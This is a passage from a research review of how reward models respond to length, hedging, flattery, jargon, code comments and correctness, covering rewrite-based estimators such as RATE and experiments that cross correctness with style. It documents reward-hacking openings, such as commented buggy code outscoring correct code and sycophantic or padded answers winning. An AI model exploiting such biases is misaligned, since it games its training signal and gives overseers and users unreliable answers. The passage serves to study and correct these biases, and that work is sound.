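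Language models can also propose attributes directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) uses them to compress preference data into written principles. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to describe how the two items in each pair differ, then groups the descriptions into shared features. Its statistical model assumes that a feature is more likely to come up when the items differ more on it, and that the item with more of it usually wins on that feature. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 of the planted features it was meant to recover.

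That test shows that the method can find real differences between texts, but not that a language model can explain why a person chose one of them. Prolific had a language model explain people's choices, turned the explanations into attributes, and scored those attributes again without showing which response had won. The explanations had sounded convincing when the language model knew the outcome, but adding the attributes made predictions of new choices 1.4 percentage points worse.

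### What predictive accuracy shows about causes

If a regression predicts new choices well, its attributes carry information about those choices, but people may not care about the attributes themselves. For example, if annotators always pick the correct answer, and the correct answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response would predict 80% of their choices even though length doesn't affect them. The same rule would be wrong every time on new pairs in which the incorrect answer is always longer.

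A formula can match a reward model's accuracy without working like the reward model. The formula of Sharma and colleagues was right about 71% of the time and the preference model about 72%. Their predictions could have matched on as few as 43% of pairs, if the two were never wrong on the same pair. Comparing their predictions directly would be more informative, but even complete agreement on ordinary responses wouldn't show what happens when only one attribute changes.

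An attribute can be important even if it predicts preferences with low accuracy. One that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 53% is almost useless for predicting individual choices, but best-of-N sampling can amplify its effect.

A more serious difficulty is that some attributes predict choices for reasons outside the text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 prediction tasks, such as which papers win prizes and which jokes get votes. It screened out criteria that seemed to stand in for something else, such as the time of day when someone posted, and compared the rest with models trained on the full text. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the remaining criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that those models could predict, but they captured less in creative writing and peer review.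 A short list of attributes can therefore leave out much of what people consistently reward, even after a thorough search.

Correlations that are misleading about the annotators can still help to predict what a reward model will learn, as with sustainability.

Movva and colleagues tested one such prediction by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then training a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss on the other questions. The original labels on those pairs had therefore made the reward model less safe. Refusal may not fully explain the change, because the swap also reversed the preference for any other attributes that differed between the paired responses.

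## Experiments that rewrite one attribute at a time

Existing responses that differ in hedging usually differ in other ways too. For a fairer comparison, a researcher can take one response, ask a language model to add or remove the hedge, and score both versions with the reward model. This takes far less work than writing sixteen versions of every answer, and researchers have already done it with several reward models. But the language model rarely changes only what the researcher asked it to change.

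### Text as a treatment

Studies of cause and effect usually compare people who received a treatment, such as a drug, with people who did not. In a study of writing, the text is the treatment, and hardly any two texts are the same. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts students. The instructor can't estimate the effect of one exact description from past records, because almost every description appears only once. Knowing that effect would also be of little use, since no university would give every course the same description. The instructor needs to know which features of a description, such as a conversational style, raise enrollment.

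To study a feature, the researcher needs a rule for deciding which texts have it. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call this rule a codebook function in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. To record whether a political candidate is a lawyer, for instance, a researcher could search biographies for the word "lawyer", search for a longer list that includes "attorney" and "law school", or have people read the biographies. No codebook function is correct for every purpose, but the label should match what the rule measures, and researchers can easily choose one that is too broad. For example, "the effect of hedging" is too broad a label for the result of an experiment that uses a single hedge.

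*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes two effects of an attribute. Funny film scripts, for example, also tend to be optimistic. The natural effect of humor is the difference in outcomes between funny and unfunny scripts as they are, so it includes some of the effect of optimism. The isolated effect is the difference when the rest of the language has the same distribution in both groups. To measure how much hedging itself changes a reward model's score, we need the isolated effect.

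A rewrite that changed only one attribute would measure that attribute's effect directly, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats such rewrites as intractable and uses a language model's approximations instead. Even replacing one pronoun can change something else. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a test of gender bias in which switching to the singular "they" also changed "was" to "were" in 34 of 240 pairs. In those 34 pairs, the reward model ArmoRM-8B preferred the neutral version to the female one 71% of the time, more often than in the other pairs.

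### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), by Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), proposes using imperfect rewrites by comparing two rewritten texts instead of a rewritten text and an original.

Let W be 1 if a response y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let R(y) be its reward score. The naive estimator uses only the original responses:

naive = average R(y) where W = 1 − average R(y) where W = 0.

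It includes the effect of anything else that differs between the two groups. Now let Re(y, w) be a language model's rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The single-rewrite estimator averages these differences:

- if W = 1: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

Both texts now have roughly the same content, but only one of them has been through the rewriter. RATE rewrites the rewrite, setting the attribute back to its original level, and averages these differences instead:

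- if W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over responses with W = 1 estimates the effect on responses that originally had the attribute, and the average over responses with W = 0 estimates the effect on those that didn't. These effects can differ, so a researcher should decide which one matters. Averaging the two, weighted by their shares of the data, gives the overall effect.

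Reber and colleagues illustrate the method with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews, it fixed the typos without being asked.

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
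| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a large penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both texts in that comparison have had their typos fixed and the gain from fixing them cancels.

More generally, suppose the attribute's true effect is e and rewriting raises any response's score by p. The single-rewrite difference is e + p for responses that lacked the attribute and e − p for those that had it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size and gain equally from rewriting. The double-rewrite difference is e in both groups.

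### Two assumptions and how they fail

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos, for example, as long as it is equally likely to do so when making a review positive as when making it negative. The second is that these changes add to the reward without interacting with the target attribute or with anything else the rewriter leaves alone:

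R = (part that depends on the attribute and the unchanged features) + (part that depends on the unintended changes).

The second part then has the same average in both rewritten texts, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, not as a description of how language models usually rewrite.

One of their examples breaks the first assumption. A response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree was "unable to" provide them, which reversed the facts. When it made the text positive again, it restored the facts. The ArmoRM scores were 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the negative version and 0.109 for the second positive one. The double-rewrite difference of 0.070 therefore combines the reward for positive sentiment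 with the reward for being correct. Rewriting twice can't separate the two, because only the negative version contains the error.

The invented reward formula from the worked design shows how the second assumption can fail. Flattery adds 0.6 points to a wrong answer and takes 0.2 from a correct one. Suppose the rewriter corrects every wrong answer, whether it is adding a compliment or removing one. The first assumption holds, because both rewritten texts contain the same correction. But comparing them measures the effect of flattery on a correct answer, so RATE would estimate −0.2 for the originally wrong answers, where the true effect is +0.6. When an attribute's effect depends on something the rewriter changes unintentionally, RATE measures that effect in the changed text instead of the original.

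Some responses have no clear level of the attribute to change. After the two sentiment rewrites, a neutral question about how to fold clothes uniformly became one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and they revise their instructions when the rewriter makes mistakes, such as when GPT-4o answered a question instead of rewriting it. Egami and colleagues recommend developing a codebook on one set of documents and estimating effects on another. The same precaution makes sense for rewriting instructions, because a researcher might otherwise keep the instruction that happened to produce a striking result.

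### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the estimators where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the full version of the vowel experiment, they increased the share of misspelled words in reviews that started with a vowel and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

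For the second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, a model that estimates how likely a review is to be positive. Review length should have little effect on its output. They selected about 9,000 film reviews so that long reviews were equally common among positive and negative ones, then repeated the analysis with increasingly unequal selections. In the last selection, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply as the imbalance grew. Both rewrite methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward and RATE's did not.

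A third test used a real reward model, ArmoRM, and helpfulness, an attribute that should matter. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on how often helpful answers in the sample are also complex. The naive estimate rose as helpfulness and complexity became more correlated, while both rewrite estimates stayed almost constant. These tests show that RATE handles correlations in the original data well. They provide less evidence about errors that the rewriter introduces in one direction only.

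With leading reward models and ordinary data, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with an NCSOFT model meant to correct some of its biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may penalize complexity.

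Their printed examples show how this can happen. A short, untidy answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer, better-formatted version scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, it scored 0.163, so most of the gain remained without the extra length. Across the eight randomly chosen answers printed for this attribute, the longer version scores higher by an average of 0.019 in the single-rewrite comparison and 0.002 in the double-rewrite comparison. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that much of the apparent reward for length was a reward for tidier writing.

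Researchers still often compare a rewrite with its original. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a score for how well a response matches the intent of its prompt. The score was higher for the human-preferred response than for a stylistically altered rewrite of it in 87.7% of pairs. The score may resist padding and flattery, as intended, but it may also respond to other traces of rewriting, because only one text in each pair had been rewritten.

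### Comparing reward models with people

RATE can show that a reward model favors an attribute, but not whether it should. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added human judgments to the same kind of rewritten pairs. It studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each attribute.

The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, which call for specific answers. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to increase the attribute, and then rewrote that version to reduce the attribute. As in RATE, the researchers compared the two rewrites.

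Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Recruited participants judged the pairs for four of the attributes, and the researchers judged those for vagueness, which required expertise. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the responses in the same pairs, and three judge models compared the responses in each pair.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. For the reward models, the averages were:

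| Attribute | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% |

The upper limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%. The judge models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, much more often than people did.

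The results for structure and jargon show why a human benchmark is necessary. If we treated 50% as neutral, structure's skew of 89.5% would look like the worst bias in the table, but people preferred the structured versions about as often. Jargon's skew is close to 50% and would look harmless, but people chose the jargon-heavy version only a fifth of the time.

The reward models and people chose sycophantic versions about equally often but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, while two unrelated sets of choices with the same skews (47.5% and 20.9%) would disagree on about 49%. The reward models were therefore no better than chance at picking out the answers in which people liked jargon.

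Some of this disagreement comes from the human judgments. The researchers score agreement on a pair as 1 if all three people agree and 2/3 if they split two to one, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. People could also answer "tie", which lowers the average expected from chance. The reported averages are 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. For length and sycophancy, the majority vote on a single pair is little better than noise, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it. The overall human preference for shorter versions is more secure, because 33.7% is well below half.

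A human majority is also not always right. People chose sycophantic answers about half the time, and a reward model that made the same choices would have a miscalibration of zero while still rewarding sycophancy. GPT-4o produced these answers under an instruction to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. This mixes flattery with agreement, so the results can't show whether people or models responded to the flattery or to the agreement.

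The instructions for other attributes also make RATE's first assumption less plausible. To reduce vagueness, GPT-4o was instructed to go deeper into the most relevant point, which adds substance that the vague version lacks. People who chose the less vague version may have done so for the extra information. The printed instruction for reducing structure duplicates the one for reducing sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, since removing only agreeable language would have left both versions structured.

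### From training data to retraining

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that response 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that the reward models could have learned.

The researchers then correlated the difference in each attribute with the choices made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the added attributes on average, and +0.36 for a reward model, which tended to favor them. Squaring these correlations suggests that about 13% of the variation in the model's choices is associated with the attributes, compared with between 1 and 2% for people. This fits the researchers' suggestion that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their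 training data, although they didn't test this by training a model on data without those patterns.

Instead, they retrained the existing reward models to favor each attribute less. They took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned on 500 to 1,000 such examples per attribute. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

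| Attribute | Change in skew, percentage points | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Miscalibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. The models had not favored structure or sycophancy more than people did, so pushing them away from these attributes may have made agreement with people worse. The models' general preference for longer answers weakened, but they did not become clearly better at choosing the same answers as people.

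The fall in skew is hard to explain as a general penalty on GPT-4o's rewriting, because both responses in each test pair were rewrites. The reward models could have learned such a penalty from the training pairs, in which only the rejected response was rewritten. Further training of any kind might also have reduced the skew. *RewardExplainer* includes a control for this in a similar experiment. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, training on pairs aimed at its biases raised accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. On a second test of bias, the targeted pairs gained 5.5 points and the ordinary data gained 1.1.

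### Two findings about length

The two papers seem to disagree about length. Reber and colleagues suspect that length bias is mostly an artifact, while Bharadwaj and colleagues count it among the biases of reward models. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because the papers compare reward models with different things.

RATE's estimates are smaller than naive ones, which include the effects of better content and formatting. A skew of 60.1% is also consistent with a small effect. If the score differences follow a bell curve, winning 60% of the time means the average difference is only about a quarter of their standard deviation. With 100 queries, a skew of 60% is not very far from the 50% expected if length had no effect.

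In the second paper, length counts as a bias because people preferred the shorter version about two thirds of the time. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on length would have a skew of 50%. It would still have a length bias in this sense, because it would favor longer answers more often than people do.

The studies also used different texts and different reward models. Reber and colleagues measured length effects on film reviews and on explanations written by people, where a longer version may add useful detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers that GPT-4o had already tried to make as helpful as possible, so the extra words were more likely to be padding. Most plausibly, reward models give modestly higher scores for length itself, with an effect much smaller than the raw correlation suggests but too large for answers that are already complete.

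### Steering the text and controlling for the rest

Researchers can also vary an attribute without rewriting, by changing a language model's internal activity while it writes. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature that corresponds to a concept, such as insults, and strengthen it by different amounts. They designed the method for experiments on human readers, but a reward model could score the same texts.

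Steering also changes more than the attribute it targets. In one example, a language model replied to a speaker who wanted a city to ban leaf blowers. Without extra steering, the model supported the ban. With moderate steering toward insults, it politely opposed the ban, and with strong steering, it attacked the speaker. An experiment comparing these replies would mix the effect of insults with the effect of disagreement.

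Using a text's embedding to control statistically for everything else in the text does not work, because a good embedding also encodes whether the text is insulting. Holding the embedding fixed therefore leaves no insulting and non-insulting texts to compare, a problem statisticians call a lack of overlap.

Lin and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which a more detailed representation of the rest of the text captures more of what influences the outcome but leaves less overlap. They derive a limit on the bias that depends on the omitted information, the lack of overlap, and assumptions about how much the omitted language matters. They use this limit to calculate how much information an analysis could miss before the sign of its estimate would be in doubt.

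Feldman and colleagues' correction is a form of residualization. For each number in the embedding, they predict its value from the treatment (here, whether the feature is strong or weak) and subtract the prediction. The treatment is harder to predict from what remains, so they can use the remainder as a control. To test the correction, they generated 607,500 steered texts, kept only the coherent ones in the top and bottom fifths of feature strength, and simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. Both the bias and the typical error were much smaller than with full embeddings.

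The correction restores overlap, but it doesn't remove the omitted-variable bias that unintended changes cause. If steering toward insults also increases disagreement, residualization subtracts that increase from the control, so the estimated effect of insults still includes the effect of the added disagreement.

Feldman and colleagues account for this by proving that the error is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the other features still differ between treated and untreated texts after controlling, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to them. The bound is reassuring only if δ is small, which we can't check from the residualized embedding. The simulations could not produce this kind of bias because the outcomes depended only on the treatment and the residualized embeddings. Rewriting twice works better when the unintended changes are the same in both directions, but neither method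 removes changes that occur in only one direction, as in the leaf-blower example.

### What a single rewrite can miss

Changing one attribute at a time tests only the attributes someone thought to include. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to read two scored responses and describe behaviors the reward model may have rewarded, without choosing from a fixed list. Another language model then adds each described behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, adding the behavior raised the score 65% of the time, removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, and both happened for 48% of the descriptions. An earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes produced both changes only 21% of the time.

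These tests compare rewrites with originals. If rewriting improves most texts a little, adding a behavior will seem to work too often and removing it too rarely. That would match the gap between 65% for adding and 59% for removing. The gap may also exist because removing a behavior is harder than adding one.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method found six behaviors that might raise scores without improving the answer. They include padding, more formal wording, repeating details from the user's question, and giving precise figures for uncertainty. "I'm not certain, but I think" and "with roughly 80–90% confidence" both express uncertainty, but a reward model might penalize the first and reward the second. An experiment on hedging that used only the first would miss the difference.

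Most of these experiments also treat attributes as present or absent. They can show that a longer version scores higher, but not whether the gain stops after fifty words or continues for five hundred. Researchers would need several versions of different lengths to find out. Because each pair is meant to change only one attribute, the estimate averages over whatever else the responses contain, and researchers can't detect interactions between attributes unless they also vary a second one.

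## Experiments that cross correctness with style

A few experiments have varied correctness and style together, usually one style attribute at a time. None varies length, hedging, flattery and correctness at once, but they are the closest anyone has come to a conjoint study of reward models.

### Six versions of each answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the incorrect sentence's score to 4.66.

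There are nine ways to pair a correct response with an incorrect one. In the benchmark, a pair is Easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model of the time, from Skywork, chose the correct response in only 46.6% of Hard pairs.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a newer reward model on Skywork's preference data. It chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs. These figures give rough part-worths if we assume the score gaps follow bell curves with the same spread in all three groups. Correctness is then worth about 0.54 standard deviations and a more elaborate style about 0.67.

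Wang and colleagues then reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model to try to raise accuracy on Hard pairs and lower it on Easy ones. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard pairs, fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs and fell by 1.5 on Normal pairs. By the same rough calculation, the value of style dropped to 0.23 and the value of correctness to 0.50, so the model had become less sensitive to style but no better at recognizing correct answers.

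Accuracies record which response scored higher but not by how much, so they don't show whether the reward for correctness changes with style. The styles in RM-Bench also differ in content. GPT-4o wrote the short versions by summarizing the detailed ones, which cut correct general-knowledge answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40.

### Correct and buggy code, with and without comments

Adding comments to computer code changes its style without changing what the program does. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, took 353 short Python problems with known solutions. They made a buggy version of each solution by changing one element, such as a plus sign to a minus, and checked that it failed the problem's tests. They then added comments and a docstring (a description inside the function) to both versions and ran the tests again. An open-source reward model from OpenAssistant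 scored all 1,412 programs.

One problem asks for the cubes of the numbers in a list:

| | Terse | Commented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (x ** 3) | −0.984 | −0.893 |
| Buggy (x ** 4) | −1.131 | −0.955 |

The commented program that computes fourth powers outscores the terse one that correctly computes cubes.

Averaged over all the problems, comments added 0.083 points to correct code and 0.154 to buggy code. Correctness was worth 0.158 points in terse code but only 0.087 in commented code. We can calculate the interaction from either pair of numbers:

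- from the effects of comments: 0.083 − 0.154 = −0.071
- from the effects of correctness: 0.087 − 0.158 = −0.071

The results must match because both calculations combine the same four averages in a different order. Comments therefore removed about 45% of the reward for correctness.

The confidence intervals for the two effects of correctness don't overlap (0.128 to 0.187 and 0.069 to 0.106), which is enough to show that the interaction isn't zero. Those for the two effects of comments do overlap (0.011 to 0.157 and 0.078 to 0.228), which could be misread as evidence of no interaction. They are wider because the effect of comments varies much more from problem to problem.

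That variation also affects which program wins. The reward model chose terse correct code over commented buggy code 50.7% of the time, as we might expect from an average lead of only 0.158 − 0.154 = 0.004 points. When the correct code had the comments instead, its average lead was 0.241 points, but it won only 61.5% of the time. When both programs had the same style, correct code won about 75% of the time, even though its average lead was smaller.

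Comments can raise the average lead and still lower the win rate because their effect varies so much from problem to problem. For correct code, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between problems, far larger than the average effect of 0.083, so comments must lower the score on many problems. The average score effect alone doesn't show how often comments change the winner.

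Weon and Kang repeated the experiment with a larger OpenAssistant model, and then with the original model on 146 problems from another benchmark, HumanEval.

| | Original model, 353 problems | Larger model, same problems | Original model, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments added to correct code | +0.083 | −0.335 | +1.241 |
| Comments added to buggy code | +0.154 | −0.245 | +1.238 |
| Correctness in terse code | +0.158 | +0.241 | +0.039 |
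| Correctness in commented code | +0.087 | +0.150 | +0.041 |
| Terse correct code beats commented buggy code | 50.7% | 68.3% | 1.4% |

The larger model penalized comments, but they still reduced its reward for correctness, this time by about 38%. This makes it less likely that the interaction occurs because scores flatten out near the top of the scale. Flattening would shrink the gap between correct and buggy code if comments raised the scores, but in the larger model comments lowered the scores and the gap still shrank. Perhaps both models detect a one-character bug less easily in a longer text. On HumanEval there was almost no interaction, but the original model barely distinguished correct code from buggy code there.

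Comments help people read code, so preferring commented code isn't necessarily a mistake. The problem is that, in the reward model's score, a few comments can make up for a program that doesn't work.

The effect also depended on the style of the comments. Only one of the four templates raised the original model's score for correct code, and the main experiment used that template for every problem. A second template, with nearly the same length and number of comments, lowered the score by 0.159 points. Comments at the ends of lines lowered it by 1.150, and a description at the top of the file with some blank lines lowered it by 0.340.

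### Subtracting the effect of style

Weon and Kang used the audit to test residualization. They predicted each score from nine surface features, including character count, comment density and whether the program had a docstring, and subtracted the prediction. They fitted the regression for each prediction on other problems, so that a program's own score couldn't influence its prediction.

The effect of comments fell from 0.083 to −0.041 on correct code and from 0.154 to 0.035 on buggy code, and both new confidence intervals include zero. The correct program now beat the buggy one 58.6% of the time when only the buggy one had comments and 55.0% when only the correct one did. The reward for correctness hardly changed, at 0.160 points in terse code and 0.084 in commented code, so the interaction remained, at −0.076. Correct and buggy versions of a program have almost identical surface features,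 so the correction subtracts the same amount from both and can't change the gap between them.

Correcting for length alone, with a linear correction for the number of characters, inflated the effect of the original comments from 0.083 to 0.620 on correct code and from 0.154 to 0.682 on buggy code. The fitted line must have sloped downward, because the correction raised the scores of longer programs. Yet the versions with docstrings were the longest and had the highest average score. The downward slope probably came from differences between problems. For instance, harder problems may need longer solutions and get lower scores. Giving each problem its own intercept would remove that source of error.

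Even then, length would be a poor predictor of this reward model's scores. Adding a single comment line lowered the score by about 0.2 points, while adding a docstring, which is longer, raised it. Weon and Kang tried the straight line and three flexible curves for length, but none brought all four effects (a comment line or a docstring, on correct or buggy code) close to zero. The nine features together did, because they include whether a program has a docstring.

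But the nine-feature correction didn't carry over to new templates. It changed the effect of the second template from −0.159 to +0.195, overshooting zero. It shrank the effect of end-of-line comments from −1.150 to −0.185 but doubled the effect of the description at the top of the file, from −0.340 to −0.695. Refitting the correction on two templates worsened the results for the other two.

Newer judge models depended much less on these features. Weon and Kang asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to rate the correctness of the same programs from 0 to 100. In a sample where comments were equally common on correct and buggy code, the features explained none of the variation in the ratings, compared with 18% for the reward model. Haiku rated the correct program higher in 83% of pairs, Sonnet in 94% and Opus in 98%, compared with 58% for the reward model.

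Some of this difference may come from the task, because the judges were told to rate correctness and the reward model was not. A real effect can also explain only a small share of the variation in scores. Comments changed the larger OpenAssistant model's score by about 0.3 points but explained only 2.3% of the variation, because scores varied so much between problems. The average effect of comments on each judge's ratings would be a better test.

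Residualization can also lower judges' measured accuracy when style and correctness go together. Weon and Kang changed the set of programs so that every correct one had comments and no buggy one did. The surface features then explained 71% of the variation in Opus 5's ratings, although neither the judge nor its ratings had changed. Subtracting the part of the ratings that these features predicted lowered Opus 5's success rate from 97.9% to 70.5%, and Haiku 4.5's from 82.0% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. The correction treated the judges' ability to recognize correct code as a preference for comments.

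A similar problem arose with existing text. Weon and Kang used SQuAD, a set of questions with passages that answer them. They corrected a model's relevance scores for surface features, such as the words a sentence shares with the question, and measured how often a relevant sentence outscored an irrelevant one. The correction raised this rate from 0.71 to 0.88 among examples that surface features alone would misclassify, but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.84 overall. A researcher who tested only the difficult examples would have missed the overall decline.

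### Verbose and hedged answers

The reward models in the code audit are old and small. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer ones, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), along with the larger OpenAssistant model from the audit.

To test for length bias, the researchers used grade-school mathematics problems. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved each problem many times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length. The same model then expanded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

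To test hedging, the researchers used multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They worded both correct and wrong answers directly ("The answer is…") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). The last column of the table shows how much less often the correct answer beat a direct wrong answer when the correct answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one | Drop when the correct answer is hedged, percentage points |
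|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |

The OpenAssistant model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it strongly favored long ones. In the code audit, the same model penalized comments, even though they make code longer. Its preference for length apparently doesn't extend from explanations to code.

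All four newer models penalized verbosity. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, which may have overcorrected. Some of the drop in score may also be justified, because a small language model can introduce mistakes when it expands a solution to almost three times its length.

Correlations would have suggested the opposite, that the models prefer longer responses. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer responses higher scores. For the AllenAI model, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.37, even though verbosity lowered its accuracy by 25 percentage points in the experiment. Good answers in the benchmark may tend to be longer, which would be another case of omitted-variable bias.

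The length experiment omits one of the four combinations, verbose wrong solutions. It shows how verbosity changes the scores of correct solutions relative to a fixed wrong one. To tell whether correctness and verbosity interact, we would also need to know whether verbosity lowers the scores of wrong solutions by the same amount.

The hedging experiment covers all four combinations of correct or wrong answers with hedged or direct wording. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On the mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The models also usually scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, even though hedging a wrong answer would be more honest. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the same Skywork model scored the direct version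 of a wrong answer higher about 98% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on one dataset, PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

These win rates are too close to 100% to measure an interaction. On MMLU questions that Skywork's Llama model got right, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time, compared with 98% for wrong answers. The two rates could be this similar even if a hedge lowered the score of a wrong answer by one point and that of a correct answer by five. The average score differences would show whether the hedge's effect depends on correctness. The hedge also adds seven words to a very short answer, so some of its effect could be due to length.

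In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, simpler experiment that crossed correctness with confidence. They appended high or low confidence scores to a benchmark's chosen and rejected responses. Two reward models consistently favored high confidence for both chosen and rejected responses.

### When the user suggests an answer

Agreement is harder to separate from correctness, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Suppose a question has two possible answers, being correct adds c points to the score, and agreeing with the user adds a points. If the user is wrong, the correct answer disagrees and the wrong answer agrees, so the correct answer leads by

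c − a.

If the user is always wrong, we can measure only this difference. A lead of 0.5 points fits a model that gives 2 points for correctness and 1.5 for agreement, but it also fits one that gives 0.5 for correctness and nothing for agreement. If the user is right, the correct answer is also the agreeing one, and it leads by

c + a.

If this lead is 3.5 points, then c must be 2 and a must be 1.5. The experiment therefore needs users who are sometimes right.

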